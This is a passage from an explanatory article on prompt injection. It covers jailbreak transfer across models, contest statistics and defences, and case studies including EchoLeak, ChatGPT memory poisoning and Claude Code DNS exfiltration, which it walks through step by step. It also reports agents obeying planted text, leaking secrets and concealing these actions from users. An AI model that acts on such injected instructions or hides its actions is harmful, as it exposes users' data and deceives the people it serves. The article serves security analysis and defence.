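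Attacks transfer much better in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The team suggests that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit something general in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks work on weak models. The figures may be somewhat too high, because contestants could adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on the next. Strong attacks also take many attempts to find. Contestants needed about 200 for each success against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

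Other experiments show the same asymmetry. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks on models from 2023 to 2025, gives average transfer rates of 4 to 43 percent for 13 methods, and three of the methods worked better on the new target than on the model the prompts were built for. In *SEAL* (2026), which concerns malicious text hidden in an agent's tools, attacks tuned on Qwen transferred well to Llama models, which are easier to attack, but attacks tuned on Llama transferred less well to Qwen. Some of the attacks tuned on small open models also worked against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, so the barrier that Hofer and colleagues found doesn't hold for every kind of attack.

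Models from different companies also share conventions. In the *CounterSteer* replays, the attacks that carried over mostly forged the format that separates the user's words from everything else, using fake turns of conversation or fake commands to a tool. These forgeries made up 90 to 97 percent of the successes on both gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, and Qwen3-30B. Most attacks in the collection instead disguised their text with codes or odd spacing, and these worked on only about 0.4 percent of tries. Those disguises target a particular detector, whereas every chat model has to learn some way of marking who is speaking.

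All of these tests reuse a fixed text, but an attacker can also reuse the skill of writing such texts. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it whenever the target obeyed. Training it directly against leading models failed at first, because no attempt succeeded and the small model had no success to learn from. So they trained it on progressively harder targets, first GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna and finally GPT-5.6-Terra. It then succeeded in 45 percent of 560 test cases on GPT-5.6-Terra within ten tries each, compared with zero after direct training.

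The team then tested the same attacker, without further training, on six models that had not been used to train it. It broke 47.3 percent of the cases on GPT-6-Luna within ten tries. It broke 35.5 percent on Muse-Spark-1.2, which rose to 82.3 percent after some training on that model. Blocking previously used attack texts would not stop this kind of attack, because the attacker writes new ones for each case.

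Some situations were far easier to attack than others. A single try against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded 18.3 percent of the time. If every case were equally easy, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed in 1 − 0.817¹⁰, or about 87 percent, of cases. The actual figure was 45 percent. Two applications built on the same model can therefore face quite different risks from the same attacker.

An application's exposure can also change when the provider updates the model. *PHANTOM* (2026) used open models to generate attacks on models that pair images with text, then tested the attacks on commercial models. In one of its two sets of results, the average success rate was 7.9 percent on Claude Opus 4.6, 43.6 percent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 38.7 percent on Claude Opus 4.8. In the other it was 8.8, 32.6 and 26.1 percent. An application that moved from 4.6 to 4.7 would have become roughly 3.7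 to 5.5 times as exposed to these attacks without any change to its own code. Figures from commercial services also reflect both the model and whatever surrounds it. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found in a preliminary test that 21 percent of jailbreaks carried over from open to commercial models, but the commercial providers used input filters whose details are secret.

### How many attacks would break them all?

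Transfer rates describe one attack and one target at a time. An attacker who wants to reach as many systems as possible can use several attacks, and needs to know how few will do. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues turn this into a measure that they call systemic adversarial robustness. For a pool of *M* models, let *k* be the smallest number of different inputs that together break at least a chosen share of the pool. A model counts as broken if any one of the inputs works on it. The measure is

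systemic adversarial robustness = *k* / *M*.

A low value means that a few attacks are enough, and a value of 1 means that every model needs its own.

Suppose an attacker can break each of four models, A, B, C and D. If no input works on more than one model, breaking all four takes four inputs, and the measure is 4/4 = 1. If one input breaks A and B and another breaks C and D, two inputs are enough, and the measure is 2/4 = 0.5. If a single input breaks all four, the measure is 1/4 = 0.25. The ordinary attack success rate is 100 percent in all three cases because every model can be broken. The measure also depends on the share of models the attacker wants to break. In the second case, breaking half of them takes only one input, which gives 0.25.

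Finding the smallest set of inputs exactly is impractical for language models because nobody can list every possible input. The team instead uses a greedy method, which searches for one input that breaks as many models as possible, removes those models, and repeats the search on the rest until it has broken the required share. If the joint search breaks nothing, the method tries one model alone and drops that model if that fails too.

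A greedy search can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose another input breaks both B and C. If the search finds that one first, it still needs two more, for A and for D, and it reports three attacks where two would have been enough. The team proves that if *n* is the number of models to be broken and the search always finds an input that breaks at least a fraction *α* of what the best input would break, the greedy count is at most 1 + (ln *n*)/*α* times the true minimum. For eight models and a perfect search, that is about 3.1 times. Nobody can observe *α*, so the theorem gives a reason to trust the method in general but doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any particular count. The greedy count is never below the true minimum, but it may be above it.

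The team began with small programs that recognise handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 such programs, and the pool with the most varied designs and training took the most attacks to break. Then they trained one pool on labels from a single teacher. After that, breaking 85 percent of the pool took substantially fewer attacks, while the ordinary attack success rate hardly changed.

For language models, each attack was a suffix added to a harmful request, and an automatic classifier judged whether the reply was harmful. One pool had six models (five Qwen and one Llama), and the other had eight models from five developers. The team compared each pool before distillation, after distillation on DeepSeek-R1, and after further distillation on text from Claude Opus 4.6 (which the paper calls 4.5 in places). The table shows the average number of attacks per harmful request, which is the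 measure multiplied by the size of the pool.

| Pool | Share to break | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | All | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | Half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models | All | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Distilling models from shared teachers reduced the number of attacks needed to break the whole pool by 47 percent for the six models and 29 percent for the eight. Claude Opus accounted for most of the reduction in the smaller pool and DeepSeek-R1 for most of it in the larger, so neither teacher was consistently worse. Even before distillation, one or two attacks could break half the models in either pool.

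The measure can also fall because each model became easier to break. A model that answers the harmful request without an attack lowers the count, while a request for which the search never breaks enough models scores 1, the maximum, and raises the average. The team separated the two effects in a third pool, of ten small models. During distillation, the measure for 85 percent of that pool fell by 15.0 percent, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3 percent. That supports their reading, but they give no such comparison for the two pools in the table. They also have no pool in which each model learned from a different teacher, which would show how much of the change comes from sharing a teacher and how much from fine-tuning of any kind.

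The attack was also tested only on open models. The search used their internal probabilities and could make up to 60,000 trial queries for one request, which an attacker can't do to a model on a provider's servers. The main results rest on a single benchmark of 100 harmful requests, and the paper lists the six-model pool as base models without safety training, unlike the models in most products. None of the models had filters around it. The exact numbers are therefore a poor guide to ChatGPT or Claude, but the experiment shows that models with different names and makers can come to share weaknesses through what they learn from.

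### Would using several models help?

Geer and colleagues wanted no operating system to run on more than half of the machines in a critical industry. The equivalent for AI models would be to spread users over at least two. Suppose a million people use assistants built on model A, and an attacker finds a text that works on A. All of them are exposed. If half used model B instead, and the text failed there, 500,000 would be exposed.

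That is the best case, because some attacks on A may also work on B. If a share *t* of them do, the average exposure is (1 + *t*)/2 of the million people. Dziemian and colleagues measured a share of 44 to 81 percent for attacks on the strongest model, which would still leave between 720,000 and 905,000 people exposed on average. For attacks that work only on weak models, *t* is close to zero and the average exposure is close to half a million.

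Spreading users across models also reduces the size of one incident more than it reduces the average harm. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of a successful attack in a given year, independently of the other, and an attack on one doesn't carry over. With everyone on A, there is a 10 percent chance of losing a million users' data. With half the users on each model, the chance that someone is hit rises to 19 percent, but the chance that everyone is hit falls to 1 percent. The average is 100,000 people a year either way. For society, avoiding the rare disaster may be worth a great deal. A single firm that maintains two models for the same work benefits less and has two systems to secure, which was one of Schneier's objections to diversity in operating systems.

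Some applications use several models in a chain, for instance one to read incoming e-mail and another to act on its summary. If each of two models has a 10 percent chance of being fooled, and fooling either one is enough for the attack to succeed, the probability of success is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. With three models it is about 27 percent. If the attacker has to fool both models, because the first model's proposals take effect only when the second approves them, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. These figures assume that the models fail independently.

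In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker over several turns of conversation, with 60 attempts against each defender in each situation. In one situation it tried to extract a password, and in another it tried to get a forged reviewer's score accepted. As defender, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up the password 38 times and never accepted the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the password 12 times and accepted the score 47 times. The first two rows below come from these counts, and the last two are a calculation that assumes independent failures.

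| Arrangement | Password leaks | Forged score accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 63% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 20% | 78% |
| Both models, and fooling either is enough | 71% | 78% |
| Both models, and the attacker must fool both | 13% | 0% |

The chain that fails if either model fails is at least as weak as the worse model in each column. Requiring the models to agree does better than either model alone on the password and matches the better one on the score. An owner who knows these figures could also give each task to the model that handles it better, but the figures may change with the next version.

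Using a second AI model to check the first helps less if their failures are not independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies a theory from the study of software faults to the case in which one model writes software and another checks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose each model fails on 10 percent of inputs overall, but one input in ten fools each model 90 percent of the time and the rest almost never do. Both then fail together on about 8 percent of inputs, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent, so the second model adds little.

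Buying the second model from another company removes only part of this overlap because, as Ghanem points out, two companies may train on the same public text or distil from the same teacher model. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove a limit on how far a developer can avoid shared failures when training several models on one set of data. They study ordinary mistakes, such as several banks' models all rejecting the same good applicant. Retraining with fresh randomness can help if the failures come from chance in the training process, but if the data lack a certain kind of case, every model has the same gap. For a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population, a sample of 1,000 people contains none of them about 37 percent of the time. Getting that below 1 percent takes about 4.6 times as much data, however many models the developer trains.

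An owner can measure how much two models' weaknesses overlap by running the same attacks on both and counting how many succeed against both. *CounterSteer* replayed attacks on gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B, which come from unrelated developers, and 62 succeeded against both, far more than chance would produce.

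## How can text in a web page or an email take control of an assistant?

Many of the attacks that worked across applications or models were prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads. The attacker doesn't need a password or a software bug, so anyone who can send an employee an e-mail can try it.

### From the inbox to the model

Suppose the office assistant can send messages as well as read them, and an employee asks it when a supplier will deliver an order. The software copies the supplier's latest e-mail into the context window, after the system instructions and the employee's question. The model then outputs either an answer for the employee or a request to use a tool. The software runs any requested tool, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer.

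Now suppose the e-mail comes from someone imitating the supplier. It gives a delivery date, but further down it tells the assistant to send the latest contract to an outside address and not to mention this. The attacker can write these instructions in white on a white background, so the employee may never notice them, but the software copies text whatever its colour. If the model treats the instructions as part of its job, it outputs a request to send the contract. The request is correctly formed, and the software can't determine which part of the context window led to it, so it sends the contract from the employee's account. The assistant then gives the employee the delivery date without mentioning the contract. What else an attacker could reach this way depends on the assistant's permissions.

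Hofer and colleagues explain that each model has a chat template, a fixed format that joins all the messages into one sequence and puts a marker before each to show whether it comes from the system, the user or a tool. The model reads this sequence as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the markers are tokens too. To choose its next token, the model calculates how much each earlier token should influence the choice, a step known as attention. This calculation treats the e-mail and the employee's question in the same way, so nothing in the network stops the e-mail's tokens from influencing which tool the model calls.

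A developer trains the model on many conversations in which it should act on the text after a user marker and treat the text after a tool marker as information. The model learns to do this as a habit. The habit can be strong, but it competes with everything else the model has learned about which texts to obey, and the right wording can override it. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the strategy with the highest average success rate was to imitate the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already considered and approved the request.

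### Why databases could fix this and models can't

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. At first, researchers mostly studied users who attacked the application they were using. *Ignore Previous Prompt*, by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro (2022), showed that simple inputs could make a model abandon the developer's task or reveal its hidden instructions. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, then considered attackers outside the conversation, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo*. Researchers call this version, in which the user is innocent, *indirect* prompt injection.

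Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A shop's website might look up a customer by taking a command that means "find the record with this name" and pasting in whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types a quotation mark, which ends the name, and then a command of their own, the database can end up running that command too. The attack works because the database receives a single string of text and must determine from that text alone where the command stops and the name begins.

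Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries. The website first sends the database a command with a gap where the name should go. The database analyses that command and only then uses the visitor's text as the value for the gap. If the visitor types a command, the database just searches for a customer with that name. Systems adopted a similar defence after Code Red and Slammer exploited buffer overruns, marking areas of memory as data that the processor must not run.

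Both repairs work because a database and a processor use different operations for instructions and data, so an engineer can put a barrier between them. A model performs only one operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens before it. A developer can write a prompt with a gap for the e-mail, like the one in the database command, but the software fills the gap before the model reads the prompt. Marking the e-mail as data only adds tokens, which the model may not follow.

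David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote the post because many security specialists assumed that prompt injection was the same problem as SQL injection. Someone who believes that will expect a complete fix, and may connect a model to sensitive tools in the meantime. The post compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the post calls a model "inherently confusable" and advises its owner to limit what it can do, and not to use a model at all where the remaining risk is too high. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. Safe defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins, and David C fears that companies are now repeating this with AI.

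The argument shows that a model's design offers no guarantee against such attacks, which a bank or a hospital would want to know. It leaves open how often a well-trained model fails, and a model that failed once in a billion e-mails would be good enough for most purposes.

### Why not ignore every instruction in the data?

An assistant that obeyed only the user and treated everything else as information would fail at some tasks, because people use agents so that they don't have to spell out each step. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that says "Please log in first". An agent that ignores this never completes the purchase. A programmer may also tell an agent to set up a project by following its installation guide, which consists of instructions written by somebody else.

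In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 proposed defences and judged that 34 could not handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds along the way. This weakness was hard to see in older tests. In AgentDojo, the most widely used set of simulated tasks, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all require this and that all contain at least one helpful instruction from a third party. GPT-4o completed 53 percent of them without a defence and none with a filter that looks for injected instructions, because the filter could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

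Even an assistant that could detect instructions perfectly would need to know who wrote them to decide which ones to follow. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *bystanders*, whose text the agent happens to come across, from *participants*, whose information the task needs. A job applicant is a participant, so a recruiter's assistant should take into account a CV's statement that the applicant is an expert in AI security. It should not follow an instruction in the CV to hire the applicant, or accept a claim there that the personnel department has already approved the appointment, because those decisions belong to others. Similarly, an invoice may set the amount of its own bill, but an unrelated email that changes the amount is an attack, even if the resulting payment is identical.

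Applying this rule requires knowing where each passage came from and what its author has the right to decide. A web browser can identify the source of each script on a page, because scripts normally come from a stated address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent usually has no reliable record of where an instruction came from.

An attacker's text also passes more easily for part of the job when the user leaves more of the task open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In the first, the user specifies everything, as in a request to change an address to a given one. In the second, the user names the action but leaves the details to a file, as in "pay the bill in this document". In the third, the user leaves even the action open, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. With no defence in place, a standard attack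 text took over GPT-4o-mini in 87.5 percent of cases in the third group, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent in the other two. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83.3 percent compared with 54.6 and 36.2.

### How often does it work?

The largest test so far is a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute helping to judge it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants produced every kind of violation on every model. They succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions when they attacked as the agent's user, and in 27.1 percent when they planted text in material that the agent would read. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised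 purchase, the figures were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. Contestants chose their own methods, so some of the gap may come from differences in who used each method and on which jobs, but it is large enough to suggest that training had made the models better at resisting attacks from users than attacks hidden in documents.

The 2026 contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed tested only attacks that used planted text. In one task, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. A fake marketing e-mail contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The organisers gave the 13 models random names so that contestants could not pick a target by reputation.

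Two other tests replaced the contestants with automatic methods. Li, Wen and colleagues combined their 60 tasks with 28 attackers' goals to make 560 cases, and used the same stock text in all of them, which presents the attacker's request as an important message. MetaPI turns existing tests of how well agents do useful work into security tests. A language model picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, chooses a harmful goal, and then rewrites its text up to 12 times based on how the target reacts. This produced 183 attacks on 107 tasks, in personal apps, customer service and command-line work. The table shows some of the results for models without an added defence.

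| Tested by | Attack text | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Written by contestants | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| | | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| | | Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Li and colleagues | One stock text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% |
| | | Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% |
| | | GPT-4o | 37.8% |
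| Wang and colleagues | Rewritten for each task | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44–50% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears twice, with rates that differ by more than a factor of two, because the tests count different things. The contest's rate includes every failed draft of an attack. Gemini also carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but hid it from the user in only about half of those. MetaPI's standard is easier for an attacker to meet, since it counts a success as soon as the agent requests the harmful action, whether or not the action goes through. Among the newer models that MetaPI tested on the personal-app tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 resisted better than DeepSeek but still failed more than 20 percent of the time.

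### Do more capable models resist better?

A model's ability is only loosely related to its resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The correlation was −0.31, so better models were slightly harder to attack, but with so few models a correlation that size would occur by chance about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on the test, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Results from the 2025 contest also showed no consistent link. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but its resistance did not improve to match. Letting a model reason for longer before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all.

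A model can also look safe because it is weak. Llama 3.3 70B has one of the lowest attack success rates in the AgentDyn results, but it completed only 10 percent of its ordinary tasks, and a model that can't do a task for its user will often fail to do it for an attacker. AgentDojo checks for this by also giving the model the attacker's task as if it came from the user, to see whether the model can do it.

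Within Anthropic's range, the three Claude 4.5 models were harder to attack the more capable they were, and later models have improved further. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8 percent against Fable 5, 2.6 percent against Mythos 5 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. Anthropic has since reported a better result for Mythos 5.1. Each new model differs in its safety training as well as its capability, so the trend doesn't show which of the two made the models harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that the developer's training recipe matters more than capability, and the contrast between Gemini and Kimi supports this.

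A model's resistance also varies with the kind of work. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. A company would learn little from the coding result about how well the model resists attacks when it clicks through web pages.

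### What a fixed set of attacks can't show

Many benchmarks reuse the same attack texts for every model, which makes results easy to compare but also makes it easy for models to learn the texts. Li and colleagues think that many newer models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, were probably trained on the stock text they used, so their main results cover older models. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the same text took over an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 percent of AgentDojo cases. The model could be resisting prompt injection in general or recognising this particular text, and the benchmark result is consistent with both.

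A low score may also reflect a poor attacker. Ma and colleagues gave several automatic methods the same number of tries against an undefended GPT-4o-mini. The best of four earlier methods succeeded in 23.1 percent of cases, and the team's own method, AutoDojo, succeeded in 52.4 percent. The lower rate therefore reflected the limits of the earlier methods as well as the model's weakness. Any measured rate is a minimum that a better attack may exceed. This problem is more serious for defences, because their designers can tune them to a known attack text.

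The Decoder reports that attackers failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios, but this doesn't prove that the agent is immune. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent would meet, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent, because at that rate 129 attacks would all fail about one time in twenty. Real attackers also don't choose scenarios at random, and will look for ones that the test left out.

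Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. As with GPT-5.6-Terra, attacks succeeded far less often in some situations than in others, but the rate for a single attempt is still a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep sending emails.

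Attackers can also reuse texts that work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful texts on the models they had originally beaten, those aimed at Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The reruns repeated the original conversation exactly, which would not happen in a real inbox, so a text sent to strangers would probably work less often. Still, the contest rate of 0.5 percent mostly reflects how hard it is to find an attack on Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who has found one can send it to thousands of assistants, each of which faces a much higher risk than one in 200.

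## What can an attacker reach through an assistant's own permissions?

An assistant that obeys instructions injected through an e-mail uses access that the employee or employer has already given it, so the possible damage depends on what that access covers. Ordinary programs had a similar weakness long before language models existed.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, had lost its billing records about a decade earlier. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes,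 and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write to that directory.

The customer had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it could not specify which authority it was using for a particular request. Hardy pointed out that the code for writing debugging notes was correct when written and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

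Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if they already had access to that file.

The office assistant has the employee's authority, but its requests may originate in a stranger's e-mail. When it searches the file store, the server checks the employee's permissions and allows the search. Tokens would help less here than at Tymshare, where the customer named the output file explicitly. An employee gives the assistant a whole mailbox, and the model works out which messages matter, using a context window that may include the attacker's text. David C therefore advises developers to plan for the worst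 an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call.

### What an assistant holds

Most assistants have much less power than a kernel over the computer they run on, but they can reach further beyond it. An assistant with access to one employee's accounts may be able to use mail, documents and payment services on several companies' servers. An intruder in the kernel would have to steal the login details or hijack a signed-in session to use those accounts.

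| What the assistant can use | Layer that grants it | How it gets the access | Products with demonstrated flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, documents and chats | Connected accounts | The user or an administrator connects the account | Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT |
| Passwords and keys in files | Tools | The agent can read files or run commands where the keys are stored | Claude Code, Cursor |
| Notes that last across sessions | Memory | The software saves them and adds them to later chats | ChatGPT |
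| A command line or a network connection | Tools | The agent's maker builds it in | Manus, Devin |
| Websites where the user is signed in | Connected accounts, through the browser | The user has already logged in | Atlas, Claude for Chrome |

This access doesn't come from the model's weights or the system instructions, so two assistants built on the same model can expose their users to very different losses.

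According to a 2026 report by Menlo, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36 percent of consumers had already let agents into their e-mail, 33 percent into their web browsers, 29 percent into their cloud storage and 20 percent into their financial accounts.

### EchoLeak: stealing data with one e-mail

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single e-mail. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how they did it.

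Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming text to catch prompt injections. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. The attack also worked only if Copilot retrieved the e-mail when the employee asked a question, so the team made the message long and repeated the instructions under headings on common office topics, such as leave of absence or the induction of new staff, to match many different questions.

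Copilot couldn't send e-mail, so the attack used images to get the data out. When a browser loads an image, it contacts the server named in the image's web address, and that server receives the whole address. The planted instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive information it could find into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter for removing outside links and images missed a less common way of writing them. The browser was also set to load images only from a list of approved sites, most of them Microsoft's own. One of these was a Teams service that fetches other web pages on request, so the image's address pointed to Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

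At most, the employee would have noticed what looked like a broken image. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the e-mail, so Copilot's answer did not show where the instructions had come from.

An attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's context window, including earlier chat messages and whatever Copilot had retrieved for the employee's question. A single question would not have exposed the whole file store, but the attack could work again with the next one. Ravia knew of no setting that would have let an administrator prevent it.

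Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that customers had nothing to install and that Microsoft found no evidence of anyone using the flaw in a real attack. Because Microsoft controls the service centrally, it could fix the flaw for every customer before attackers could read about it. Slammer, by contrast, exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months.

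Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in production. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in a note on Ravia's report that he had already seen the same kind of attack in a dozen products. Those earlier attacks generally needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious document or click a link, whereas EchoLeak worked while the employee was asking ordinary questions.

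Willison calls the conditions for such an attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way of sending data out. An assistant that can read mail has the first two almost by definition. The third is easy to overlook because people rarely think of displaying a picture as a way of sending data out. Other products had the same combination. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes a flaw in a ChatGPT feature that writes reports from the web or the user's inbox. The security firm Radware showed that an attacker could use the flaw to steal sensitive information just by sending the user an e-mail. OpenAI has since fixed it.

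### Planting false memories in ChatGPT

Theft through an injected e-mail normally ends when the e-mail's text drops out of the context window, but an assistant's memory can make it last much longer. ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about the user and adds them to later conversations. In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could make the feature save false notes. OpenAI closed the report, classing the problem as a model safety issue, not a security issue.

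A month later Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that used the feature for spying. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how it worked in the ChatGPT app for Mac. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a malicious website or document. Hidden instructions there make ChatGPT save a memory that tells it to include in its answers an invisible image whose address contains the text of the conversation. Every later chat begins with that memory, so the attacker's server receives everything the user and ChatGPT write. The Flashback trojan on the Mac persisted in a similar way by restarting at every login, but it had to install a program, while this attack needed only a saved memory.

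OpenAI had known about the image trick since April 2023. In December 2023 it added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The check ran on the user's device, so OpenAI had to build it into each new app separately, and the Mac and Android apps came out without it.

In September 2024 OpenAI stopped the Mac app from leaking conversations through images. At that time a website could still plant a memory, so an attacker could still insert false information or steer later answers. Rehberger advised users to check their saved memories regularly and delete any they didn't recognise. In *HackedGPT*, the security company Tenable later reported seven more weaknesses in ChatGPT, including ways to steal information from users' memories and to make an attack persist.

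### How Claude Code leaked secrets

Programmers often keep API keys, the passwords that let one program use another company's service, in their project files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the programmer's computer and could read any file in the project without asking. It normally asked before running a command, which gave the programmer a chance to stop anything dangerous.

Rehberger noticed that some commands ran without user approval and found a list of them in the program's code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger gave the list to Claude itself and asked whether any of the commands could be misused. Claude picked out four that look up or test internet addresses. To find the numerical address behind a website's name, a computer sends out a query containing the name, which is passed along until it reaches a server run by the name's owner. A secret included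 in the name therefore reaches the owner, even if no such website exists.

A malicious instruction in a source file could therefore make Claude Code read an API key and look up a domain name that contained it. Claude's training led it to refuse when Rehberger asked for this directly, but it complied when the command disguised which file it was reading. It also refused to contact well-known security-testing sites but accepted an ordinary-looking address that Rehberger controlled.

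The commands were harmless as long as only the programmer chose what to look up. Whoever approved them in advance had judged each command by its usual purpose, much as Tymshare had judged the compiler. GCVE (2025) attributes the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, to an overly broad list of safe commands. Rehberger reported the problem on 26 May 2025 and proposed requiring permission for the four commands. Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June, and most users received it through automatic updates.

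Restricting agents to approved commands is generally difficult because a harmless command may have an option that starts another program. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how Will Vandevanter of the security firm Trail of Bits used such options in October 2025 to run arbitrary code through agents that checked only the command's name. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) showed in *Caught in the Hook* that Claude Code trusted a project's settings files, which could make it run commands and leak the user's Anthropic API key when the user opened the project. They worked with Anthropic on the fixes.

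Agents that run inside automated systems may have no person to ask. Software teams use agents to sort the bug reports that strangers submit to public projects, and these agents sometimes hold the project's access keys. Rein Daelman of Aikido Security hid instructions in a report submitted to the project for Google's Gemini coding agent and, according to SmarterArticles, obtained three kinds of access key. Google patched the flaw within four days.

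### Manus and the warning that came too late

Manus is an agent that works on a computer in the cloud. According to *Manus Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, the agent has administrator-level control of that computer, unrestricted network access, and connections to services such as Gmail, Google Drive, the payment company Stripe and the code host GitHub. Each task gets its own isolated machine, which protects the user's laptop but not the connected accounts.

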